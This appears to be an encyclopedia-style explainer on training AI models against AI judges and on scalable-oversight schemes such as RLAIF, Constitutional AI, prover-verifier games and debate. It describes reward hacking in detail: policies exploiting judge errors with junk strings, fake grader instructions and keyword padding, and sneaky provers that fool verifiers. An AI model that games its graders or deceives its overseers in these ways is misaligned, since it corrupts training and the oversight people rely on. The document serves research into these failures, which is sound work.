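# Training against AI judges in recursive and AI-assisted oversight

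## What it means to train an AI against a judge

Training against an AI judge is a form of reinforcement learning in which one AI model produces answers, a separate AI model grades them, and the grades determine how the answering model changes. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it for tasks that no simple rule can grade, such as summarizing a long report or giving legal advice. It also matters to researchers who study how to keep very capable AI systems under human control, because many of their proposals use other AI systems for part of the checking. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. An *AI judge* is any learned model whose verdict on the policy's output is used as a grade.

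### The training loop

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and sampling from those probabilities several times gives different answers to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning uses this variation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes the steps. The policy samples one or more answers to a prompt from a training set, and the judge scores each answer. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring answers less so. The cycle repeats with the slightly changed policy and a new batch of prompts.

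Training against a judge requires many judgments, even in a small experiment. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with an AI judge as the only source of reward. Each step used 32 prompts with 8 sampled answers per prompt, so the judge marked 256 answers before every update and 76,800 over the 300 steps of a run. Nobody could pay people to mark at that rate for long, which is much of the reason for using an AI judge.

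Their runs used a common algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each answer with the others sampled for the same prompt. It takes each answer's score, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the judge gives 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". If it accepts one answer out of eight, that answer's adjusted score is about +2.5 and the other seven get about −0.35 each. If it accepts seven, each of the seven gets only about +0.35. If it accepts all eight, or none, the scores don't differ, so the prompt contributes nothing to training.

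The judge's score is the only information about an answer's quality that the training update uses, and it doesn't show why the answer scored well. In the standard setup, the score applies to the whole answer, so training reinforces the sound and unsound parts of a high-scoring answer alike.

### Reward models and prompted judges

The judge can be one of two kinds of model. The older kind, the *reward model*, comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a model to predict those choices. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which set the pattern for later systems, used about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and a further 31,000 for reinforcement learning, according to Lambert. A reward model is usually itself a language model, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, *r*, for each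 prompt and answer.

The usual way to fit that number is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person would choose A. If A leads by one point, the chance is about 73%, and if it leads by three points, about 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices people made. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself.

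A reward model fitted this way predicts what raters would choose, which is not quite the same as quality. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), gives length as an example. Raters like informative answers, which tend to be long, so a reward model may end up rewarding length. Tired raters who use "longer is better" as a shortcut would make the problem worse.

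The newer kind of judge is an ordinary language model with instructions, often called an *LLM-as-a-judge*. It receives the question, one or more answers and a description of what to look for, and it returns a verdict in words. Developers don't need to collect new human comparisons to use it, and they can change its standards by editing the prompt. They can still turn its output into a number. For example, Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked the judge whether a solution's final answer was correct, Yes or No, and converted how strongly the model favored "Yes" over "No" into a score between 0 and 1. Training with feedback from an AI judge instead of people is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

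Reward models and prompted judges differ mainly in where their standards come from. A reward model gets them from comparisons, while a prompted judge gets them from its instructions and earlier training. Lambert reports that prompted judges tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on benchmarks built to test reward models. But both are learned and make mistakes that nobody has listed in advance, and these similarities are what matter when an AI is trained against either one.

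### The objective in symbols

Textbooks write the goal of this training as a single expression. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, with slightly simpler notation, the optimiser looks for the policy π that makes this as large as possible:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x) )

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy samples for it, and r(x, y) is the judge's score. E means the average over many prompts and sampled answers. π(· | x) is the policy's current probability distribution over answers to x, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. It is the log of an answer's probability under the current policy minus the log of its probability under π₀, averaged over answers the policy produces. It is zero when nothing has changed.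 The developer chooses β, which sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving. The whole second term is called the *KL penalty*.

When an answer's probability rises from 2% to 20%, the log difference is about 2.3. With β at 0.1, the penalty for that answer is 0.23 points, so the change is a net gain for the policy only if it adds more than 0.23 points to the judge's score.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the best possible policy under this objective as the starting model tilted towards high scores. In the standard version of the result, each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the judge's score, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. If two answers begin equally likely and the judge scores one of them a point higher, that answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as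 the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. An answer with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero, whatever its score.

The formula doesn't account for whether the extra point was deserved. A large β limits the damage a bad score can do by keeping the policy close to a model that presumably behaved tolerably. But *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) fairly objects that training still maximises a flawed score, only within a smaller region. The penalty is also optional. Lyu and colleagues and Wang both left it out, as did some recent large training runs for mathematical reasoning.

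### Why a learned judge is different from a rule

Some tasks need no learned judge. If a mathematics problem has a known numerical answer, a short program can compare the policy's final number with it. Lyu and colleagues used such a program as their *gold label*, the trusted measure of correctness that an experiment keeps out of the training reward and uses to evaluate the results of training. To check the program, they marked 200 responses by hand. The program agreed with them on 195, and the other five were correct answers that it rejected because they lacked the required box. A policy trained against this program would have little to gain from those errors, since at most it could learn to box its answers.

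Rules are not always safe either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes test runs in which AI agents had access to the computer's files, including outputs from earlier evaluations, and could read the answer key. But a developer can usually inspect a rule and tell what it will accept. Nobody can do that for a learned judge, because its behaviour on an unfamiliar answer depends on billions of numerical weights. Some of the answers a policy might give are bad but score highly with the judge. Training is in effect a search for high-scoring answers, since it samples thousands of them and reinforces those that score well, whether or not they deserve the score.

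The mistakes can look ordinary. In one problem from Wang's experiments, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the task was to find how many they drew altogether. The policy, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, correctly calculated that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Every line but the last was correct, and the prose was fluent. The judge, a larger model with 7 billion parameters, was given the problem and the solution but no reference answer. It scored the solution 0.82 out of 1, high enough to count as accepted. The policy's next update could then make similar answers more likely.

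One wrong answer that slips through is only a marking error. It turns into *reward hacking* when training raises the reward by exploiting such errors instead of by doing the task better. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put this into symbols by splitting the judge's score into parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

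The bias term covers any feature the judge systematically scores too high or too low, such as length, flattery or self-praise. Noise is random and favours no particular kind of answer, so it tends to average out over many samples. Because bias is systematic, it persists, and a policy can learn to raise its score by producing answers the judge overrates. On their definition, reward hacking occurs when the average bias term rises during training while average true quality stays level or falls. That is a little strict, since a policy could improve somewhat at the task while also learning to flatter, and most people would still call the flattery hacking. Neither this definition nor the looser one requires an intent to cheat.

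*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a cruder case, in which an automatic optimiser rewrote a prompt to raise the score a judge gave to an AI system's explanations. The judge put heavy weight on certain keywords, so the optimiser added a fixed preamble full of them to every explanation. This raised the scores without making the explanations any better. Because the optimiser changed the prompt and not the model's weights, the problem is not specific to reinforcement learning.

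### Accuracy on ordinary answers and on selected ones

A judge that tests as accurate before training may not stay accurate during it. The test normally measures the judge's average accuracy on a sample of ordinary answers. Training then shifts the answers the judge has to mark towards those it scores highly.

*Adversarial robustness* is a model's ability to stay correct on inputs chosen to make it fail. A model that performs superbly on average can still have very poor adversarial robustness. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a clear example from the board game Go. Researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than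 any human.

AI judges show the same split. Lyu and colleagues tested six of their judges on answers from the policy itself and found balanced accuracy (the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected) between 0.93 and 0.99. One of these judges, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, scored 0.979, yet it marked a lone opening brace, "{", as a correct answer to 63% of 471 mathematics problems. It accepted the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them on 61%.

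Both sets of figures can be true because ordinary answers rarely resemble the junk ones. Of 174,760 responses from the untrained policy, only 19 fell into any of the 14 families of junk answer that the study tracked, or roughly one in 9,000. A test on a thousand ordinary answers would most likely contain none of them, so the weakness would not show up in the judge's measured accuracy, and a developer has to test for it specifically. Not every judge has this weakness. Another judge in the study, xVerify-0.5B-I, accepted each of the 14 junk strings on at most 0.4% of problems.

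Selection does harm even without exotic strings. Before any training, Wang set the pass mark for a 3-billion-parameter judge at the level that let through 80% of correct answers. At that mark, the judge also let through 26.5% of the wrong answers from a half-billion-parameter policy. Only about a quarter of the policy's sampled answers were right at the start of training, so out of 100 answers, about 19 right ones and about 20 wrong ones pass, and around half of what the judge approves is wrong.

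The policy can only be rewarded for answers it produces, and it cannot see inside the judge, so it is not an all-powerful attacker. The FAR.AI essay itself concedes that the adversary may in practice be a fairly stupid optimisation process. The relevant accuracy is therefore how often the judge is right about the answers that training will reach, which lies somewhere between its average-case and worst-case accuracy. Experiments are needed to determine how far training drives a policy towards answers that a fixed judge gets wrong.

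### When people cannot do the judging

For much present-day work, people could do the judging instead of AI, though this is expensive. RLHF already relies on the observation that judging an answer is usually easier than writing one. But some work takes people too long to judge. Shah and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an AI that drafts legal contracts of several thousand pages. An expert lawyer would need a very long time to confirm that even one contract does what the client wanted, and training would require a great many such judgments. Speed is a separate obstacle. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an AI agent can act faster than anyone can review what it has done.

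This is the problem of *scalable oversight*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions of the term. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight in training, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The emphasis has moved from scarce human time to insufficient human ability, and a solution to one does not necessarily solve the other. More lawyers would help with a long contract, for example, but not much with an argument that no lawyer could follow.

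Shah and colleagues, who call their version *amplified oversight*, consider it successful when a person's feedback on an AI's answer is as good as it would be if that person understood all the AI's reasons for giving it and had unlimited time to reflect. No unaided person could meet this standard, so they propose using AI for part of the work. In the contract example, another AI looks for flaws and points to a few suspect lines, and a person decides whether those lines really are a flaw. In other schemes, AI systems argue against each other, or earlier evaluators help build new ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such a scheme in production.

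The person in the contract example now depends on which flaws the AI shows them and which it misses. If their verdict is used as a reward, a contract can score highly because it is good or because its flaws are ones the AI reliably overlooks. In a table of admittedly subjective ratings, the FAR.AI essay rates the risk of exploitation as high for scalable oversight as for ordinary RLHF with a reward model. It argues that whenever a helper model supplies the training signal, the main model is trained in part to exploit the helper. If an AI helps to judge, is the policy again being optimised against an AI?

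## Which oversight schemes train against an AI judge

The name of an oversight scheme doesn't settle whether an AI's help in judging a policy's work affects the policy's reward, because the same arrangement of AI systems can be used to train a model or to check its answers. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, describe scalable oversight either as a training method that gives a model an incentive to be honest, or as a check that catches false or harmful answers when the model gives them. For example, two AI systems could argue over a draft contract to help someone decide whether to sign it, and their argument could also be used to train the model that wrote the draft.

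### A test for any scheme

A scheme trains against an AI judge if it updates a policy's parameters so that a learned model will score the policy's answers higher.

The result is the same even if people wrote the judge's instructions, labelled its training data or gave it the correct answer to compare against. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the judge often accepted a lone "{" even though it had the correct answer in its prompt each time.

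The score also has to depend on what the policy writes. Suppose one model labels a thousand statements true or false, and a second model learns to predict those labels. The second model may copy the first model's mistakes, but nothing it writes can change the labels, because they existed before it produced anything. In reinforcement learning, the judge reads each new answer, and a different wording can earn a different score, which training can exploit.

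The policy's level of access to the judge also affects how easily training could find the judge's errors, though not whether a scheme trains against an AI judge. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* separates three levels of access. With black-box access, a model has only general knowledge of how evaluators tend to work. With gray-box access, it can submit inputs to the evaluator and see the results, and with white-box access, it has the evaluator's weights and source code. Ordinary reinforcement learning amounts to gray-box access because every score is the result of a query, although the policy doesn't plan these queries or see the judge's weights.

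### How a human judge becomes a learned one

Many proposals use a person as the judge. By the test, these don't train against an AI judge, but training usually needs too many judgements for this to be practical. The study by Lyu and colleagues had 36 runs of 76,800 judgements each. If a person needed five minutes per judgement (an assumption, and a low one for anything as long as a contract), one run would take 6,400 hours of marking, or more than three years of full-time work. The runs took 4.8 hours on average on a single graphics processor, so about 1,300 people would have to mark at once to keep up.

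Faster marking reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), paid markers had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem was right. At that speed, 76,800 judgements would still take 960 hours. The markers also became slower and less accurate on solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer. That model's solutions grew longer, with each problem solved in several ways, and became largely unintelligible late in training.

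In RLHF, developers ask people to judge a sample of answers and train a model to judge the rest. They can repeat the process by collecting new comparisons on the updated policy's answers and refining the reward model, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes, but the policy still trains against a learned model between these updates. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) notes that the reward in RLHF comes from an AI preference model, not from immediate human oversight. Ordinary RLHF therefore counts as training against an AI judge, and so does any proposal with a human judge if a model fitted to that person's verdicts supplies most of the rewards.

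A scheme with a "no" can still be unsafe because, as the FAR.AI essay points out, a policy can also learn to produce answers that fool people. The test only shows whether the judge is a learned model.

### Reinforcement learning from AI feedback

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compares two versions of RLAIF. In the standard version, an off-the-shelf language model picks the better answer in each of many pairs, developers fit a reward model to those choices, and the policy trains against the reward model. In the direct version, the language model itself scores the policy's answers during training. Both versions train against an AI judge, which is the reward model in the standard version and the language model in the direct one. The standard version adds a second source of error, because the reward model can misjudge answers that the language model would have judged correctly.

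The direct version performed better than the standard one in that study. AI feedback also gave results comparable to human feedback on summarization and on helpful and harmless dialogue. It improved on a model trained only by imitation, even when the labelling model was the same size as the policy or was the checkpoint the policy started from. So a judge doesn't need to be more capable than the policy to provide useful feedback. But these results describe the policies from particular training runs, and they don't show whether the judge would remain reliable under longer training.

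Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues developed at Anthropic, trains against an AI judge in only one of its two stages. The researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers, so they wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and had a model apply them.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful receives a request meant to draw out a harmful answer, such as how to hack into a neighbor's wifi. The model typically complies. It is then told to criticize its answer under one of the principles, and to rewrite the answer accordingly. After several rounds of criticism and revision, the researchers train a fresh language model to imitate the final versions. This training makes a fixed set of revised answers more probable, and no judge scores anything the new model writes, so this stage does not train against an AI judge.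 Bai and colleagues found that the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, so AI errors can still enter the training data, but the new model can only copy those errors.

The next stage works like RLHF with an AI in place of some of the human labellers. The newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful request. A separate *feedback model* is given both answers and one of 16 principles, drawn at random, and outputs a probability that each answer is the less harmful one. This produced 182,831 comparisons, which the researchers mixed with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. They fitted a preference model to the mixture, then trained the policy to raise its score. This counts as training against an AI judge because the updates change the policy and the target is a learned model. People wrote the principles, but the policy never trains on them directly. It trains on the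 preference model's approximation of how the feedback model applied them.

The policy did learn to exploit the judge. With too much training, it became overly harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or it added stock reassurance to most of its answers. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one version rejected the idea at length and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Bai and colleagues call this *Goodharting*, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people treat it as a target.

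Some of their remedies changed the judge's labels. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned more extreme responses. The researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.4 points between two answers, while a 99% preference corresponds to 4.6 points. The limit therefore greatly reduced how much the policy could gain from any one feature that the judge liked.

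Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison is somewhat biased in its favor, because the researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained a refusal over evasive ones, whereas the older human labels had tended to reward evasion.

### Prover-verifier games

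*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced a game between two models. The *prover* argues for a particular answer whether or not it is right, and the *verifier* has to work out the correct one. Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, adapted the game to large language models solving grade-school math problems. They hoped that solutions a small verifier could check would also be easier for people to check.

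They define success by two properties. *Completeness* means that a helpful prover always gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover from the same model family could produce. They prove that both properties hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the provers respond as well as they can. The proof assumes that a prover can be any fixed mapping from problems to solutions. Real language models don't meet that assumption, and nothing guarantees that training will reach the equilibrium.

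Training alternates between the verifier and the prover. In each round, the researchers first train a verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a mix of solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. The labels come from a program that checked the final answers, so this half of the round involves no AI judge.

They then train the prover by reinforcement learning, instructing it to play one of two roles, chosen at random. In the helpful role, it should give correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the "sneaky" role, incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. The reward starts from the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that problem. If this difference is +0.8, a helpful prover receives +0.8 for a correct solution and −0.8 for an incorrect one, while a sneaky prover receives the opposite. Any solution that scores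 below the average gets −1 in either role.

The prover therefore does train against a learned model, but in the helpful role it loses reward if it fools the verifier with a wrong answer, because the program detects the error. The verifier's score mostly determines which correct solutions training reinforces. In the sneaky role, the prover's whole task is to fool the verifier, and it learned to do so in the early rounds. Its wrong solutions eventually scored at least as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. In later rounds, against verifiers that had trained on earlier attempts, reaching that point took more and more training steps.

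Kirchner and colleagues also trained provers without the restriction, on the verifier's score alone. They counted an attack as successful once fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. Attacks kept succeeding until the fourth round against a verifier built with a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Against a verifier built with a hundredth, none succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the initial round. But a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily reproduce the mistakes of a model very similar to itself, but they couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings. If they are right, sharing its judge's origins gives a policy information about the judge that the three levels of access don't capture.

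Human markers working under a time limit became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds and less accurate on the sneaky prover's, although the study of sneaky solutions was a pilot with design flaws. Training the helpful prover to be easy to check also left it solving fewer problems than a model trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss of accuracy by leaving the model that solves the problem unchanged and training a separate *translator* to put its solution into checkable form. Only the translator trains against the verifier, which protects the solver's accuracy but means that readers see the text of the model trained against the verifier.

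All of this depends on known answers. In a game about legal advice, for example, there would be no program to expose a convincing wrong answer, and without that check the reward would be close to the verifier's score alone.

### Weak-to-strong training

Weak-to-strong training is meant for training a model that is more capable than its supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used a small model to stand in for a human supervisor and a large one for a future system. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those imperfect labels. They hoped the large model would draw on what it had already learned and do better than the small model.

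They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

The ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. Adding a term to the training objective that strengthened the student's confidence in its own predictions raised the recovered share to nearly 80%.

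Training a strong student on a weak model's labels isn't training against an AI judge. The updates bring the student's predictions closer to labels that the weak model has already fixed. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that supervised learning rewards a model for agreeing with whatever its judge already believes, which makes the difference look smaller. Their description is true and explains how the judge's errors get into the student, but the student still can't win the judge over with a better-sounding answer.

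Burns and colleagues found that the student picked up some of its supervisor's errors. On language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but they could identify that point only by using the correct labels. The student also agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so it must have copied some mistakes. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of them.

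The answer changes if developers then use the student as a judge. Burns and colleagues suggest doing this to get reward models more capable than people. They tried weak-to-strong training on the data behind ChatGPT's reward models but didn't train a policy against the result. Of the three kinds of task they studied, the method worked least well on reward modelling, which produces the kind of model a policy would later train against. The student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

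### The schemes side by side

The same test applies to several other proposals. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, AI systems argue against each other before a judge. In a recent experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge is a language model whose verdicts supply the reward. Recursive reward modelling trains each new policy on evaluations that people make with the help of earlier policies. Imitative amplification splits a hard question among copies of a model, then trains a new model to imitate the combined answer. Other schemes give human labellers an AI critic that points out faults, or use AI only to examine a model after training.

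| Scheme | What training updates | What the updates should raise | Does it train against an AI judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | The policy | The score from a reward model or a prompted language model | Yes. A learned model scores every new answer. |
| Constitutional AI | The policy, in two stages | The probability of revised answers, then a preference model's score | Depends on the stage. The opening stage is imitation; the reinforcement learning stage is a yes. |
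| Prover-verifier games | The verifier and the prover in turn | The verifier's accuracy on known answers, then the prover's reward | Yes for the prover, though a program stops the helpful role from gaining by wrong answers. |
| Weak-to-strong training | The strong student | Agreement with fixed labels | No, unless the student later serves as a reward model for another policy. |
| Debate | The debating models | The judge's verdict in their favor | Depends. Yes if the judge is a model, no if a person gives every verdict. |
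| Recursive reward modelling | Each new policy | The score from a reward model fitted to AI-assisted evaluations | Yes. Earlier policies help people evaluate, but a learned model supplies the reward. |
| Imitative amplification | The new model | Its match with the combined answer of the copies | No. The new model imitates answers and no judge scores its own. |
| AI critics for human labellers | The policy | Usually the score from a reward model fitted to the labels | Depends. Yes with a reward model, no if the labellers' verdicts are themselves the reward. |
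| AI checks after training | Nothing | Nothing | No, unless developers use the results to choose or change the training. |

The last row has an exception. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, runs an AI check on each and releases the one with the best result. The developer changes no parameters in response to the check, but choosing this way still favors versions that happen to get past it. The pressure is far weaker than in a training run, because ten results carry much less information than 76,800 scores.

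The answer in the first column can also differ between a proposal and an experiment on it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested debate without updating any model. They prompted existing models to argue for the true answer or the false one and calculated the reward each would have earned. Their experiment can show which answer the reward favors, but not whether a policy trained on that reward would find the judge's errors.

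### Incentive and ability to exploit the judge

Whether a scheme trains against an AI judge is a yes-or-no question, but the risk varies in degree. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates this risk by combining the main system's ability to exploit the helper that evaluates or trains it with its incentive to do so. The ratings are subjective and rest on argument, not measurements.

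Scalable oversight, which here includes debate and recursive reward modelling, is rated high for overall risk. It is rated medium for ability and high for incentive, since the helper's feedback is the training signal. Human correction may come too slowly to prevent exploitation. Imitative amplification is rated high for ability, low for incentive and medium for overall risk.

In amplification, the model is well placed to exploit its helper because the helper is a copy of it, so whatever the model can work out about its own weaknesses also applies to the helper. But it has little to gain from doing so, because it sends questions to its copies to produce a good combined answer, and a question that makes a copy fail spoils that answer. Amplification therefore steers the model away from the helper's weak points, whereas reinforcement learning would push it towards them. The remaining danger is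 mainly accidental. If one copy returns a corrupted answer, the copies that build on it may pass the error upwards until it affects the whole result.

This argument seems sound as long as the new model only imitates. If developers trained it by reinforcement learning on a learned model's score, the incentive would be the same as in RLHF, and the medium rating would no longer apply. Plain imitation learning is rated low to medium, lower than either family, but FAR.AI notes that its performance is limited to around human level. Tools used only to audit a model are also rated low to medium.

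### AI graders in laboratory training today

Anthropic's 2022 account of Constitutional AI doesn't establish how the company trains its current models. In Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, Shah and colleagues want AI to help with oversight, but they suggest that developers may want to keep monitors out of the reward because training against a monitor might teach a system to hide bad behavior.

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the reward comes from a language model that reasons in writing before it scores an answer. The researchers first train this judge by reinforcement learning, then train the policy to raise the judge's score, with the usual KL penalty. They intend this one method to work for many kinds of task, including those with no reference answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes RLAIF as a potentially dominant way of training models on tasks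 that lack known answers. These are experiments and forecasts, so they don't show how much of any commercial model's training relies on AI graders.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), from the AI training-data and evaluation company Scale AI, studies a training method for questions in medicine and science that have no single correct answer. Each question comes with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight. If the criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the grader credits the first two, the answer earns 0.8. The policy trains against an AI judge even though the rubric looks like a rule, because a learned model decides whether the answer satisfies it.

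The study also evaluated the results with a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose verdicts never entered the reward. Before training, the researchers compared candidate graders with the panel's majority verdict on individual criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel about 92% of the time in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed 83% of the time in medicine and 76% in science, where it credited about one criterion in five that the panel would not have credited. GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run, which Mahmoud and colleagues say is partly why weak, cheap graders remain common in this kind of training.

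## How a model in training finds the errors of a fixed judge

A *frozen judge* is one that developers don't update while they train a policy against it, so its errors stay the same for the whole run. Reinforcement learning has no list of these errors and no step that searches for them, so an error can affect training only if the policy writes an answer that triggers it and the judge accepts that answer.

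Even if a judge would accept a particular nonsense string every time, no update can reinforce the string if the policy never writes it. When the policy often writes a bad answer that the judge always rejects, training makes that answer rarer.

### How often a flaw earns a reward

Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in a score they call *exposure*:

exposure = answers sampled per step × propensity × false-positive rate

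*Propensity* is the share of the policy's answers that show a particular flawed pattern before training starts. The *false-positive rate* here is the share of problems on which the judge accepts that pattern as correct. Their product is the expected share of answers that show the flaw and earn a reward at each early step.

If a run has 256 answers per step, 4% of them show a flawed pattern, and the judge accepts that pattern 63% of the time, then about 6.5 flawed answers are rewarded per step. If a second flawed pattern appears in only 0.3% of answers but the judge accepts it 90% of the time, about 0.7 answers with that pattern are rewarded per step. A developer who had tested only the judge would worry more about the second pattern, even though the first is initially rewarded about nine times as often.

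The gap then widens, because each reward makes a pattern slightly more frequent. In the main experiment by Lyu and colleagues, each pattern that the policy came to exploit had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before it took off. The time to take-off was nearly inversely proportional to exposure. On their fitted curve, the pattern earning 6.5 rewards per step takes off at about step 40, and the one earning 0.7 takes off after step 400. The second figure is an extrapolation, because no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in those runs.

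### Testing the prediction

The experiment needed flaws that the policy would produce often enough to matter, but the untrained policy almost never produced any, so the researchers planted them. They used 14 patterns, none of which contains a real attempt at the problem. These included stray symbols, gibberish, opening phrases with no working after them, bare claims that the answer is correct, and fake instructions to the grader.

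To plant the patterns, the researchers took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced some with flawed strings and briefly trained the policy to imitate the mixture. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so every pattern appeared once at each level whether or not the judges tended to accept it. They then measured each pattern's propensity on 4,000 fresh answers and its false-positive rate on 471 problems, and recorded the exposure scores before training.

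The main experiment had 36 runs and seven judges. Four judges each marked hard problems in three runs and easy ones in another three, for a total of 24 runs. The other three judges marked only hard problems, in nine runs. The last three runs were controls with no planted patterns. A problem counted as hard if the untrained policy had solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it had done so five to seven times. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once wrong but accepted answers of that type had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two checks in a row.

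In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 runs, it had neither.

The false-positive rate is much better at predicting whether a policy will exploit a pattern at all, which is an easier question. Across the 24 runs with the original four judges, an exploited pattern had a higher exposure than an unexploited one in about 97% of comparisons, and a higher false-positive rate in about 94%. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers predicted exploitation worse than chance. Testing the judge alone can therefore find most of the dangerous flaws, but it is a poor guide to which one the policy will exploit first.

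Six smaller runs separated the two factors more cleanly. Each used two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The researchers chose them so that one was more frequent and the other was more often accepted. The pattern with the higher exposure won in all six runs. Predictions based on false-positive rates alone would have been wrong in four runs, and predictions based on propensity alone would have been wrong in the other two.

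The researchers also repeated four of the main runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern the model had originally exploited first, the first exploitation came only 10 and 20 steps later, with a different pattern.

Exposure predicts only the start of this process. In one of the smaller runs, a pattern that the judge accepted 61% of the time began to spread rapidly at step 50. A second pattern, which the judge accepted 90% of the time but the policy had rarely produced, did so at step 70 and had replaced the first by the end. Once one pattern fills most of the policy's output, another can spread only if the judge accepts it more often. The false-positive rate may therefore matter more later in a long run than at the beginning, provided the policy still samples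 the other pattern.

### Why hard prompts make exploitation easier

All the exploitation in the main experiment occurred on hard problems. In 7 of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty, the policy exploited a flaw on the hard problems but not on the easy ones.

The likely explanation lies in the way GRPO adjusts each score by its group's average and standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, the average is q and the standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7). An accepted answer's adjusted score, called its *group-normalised advantage*, determines how strongly the update reinforces it:

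advantage = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

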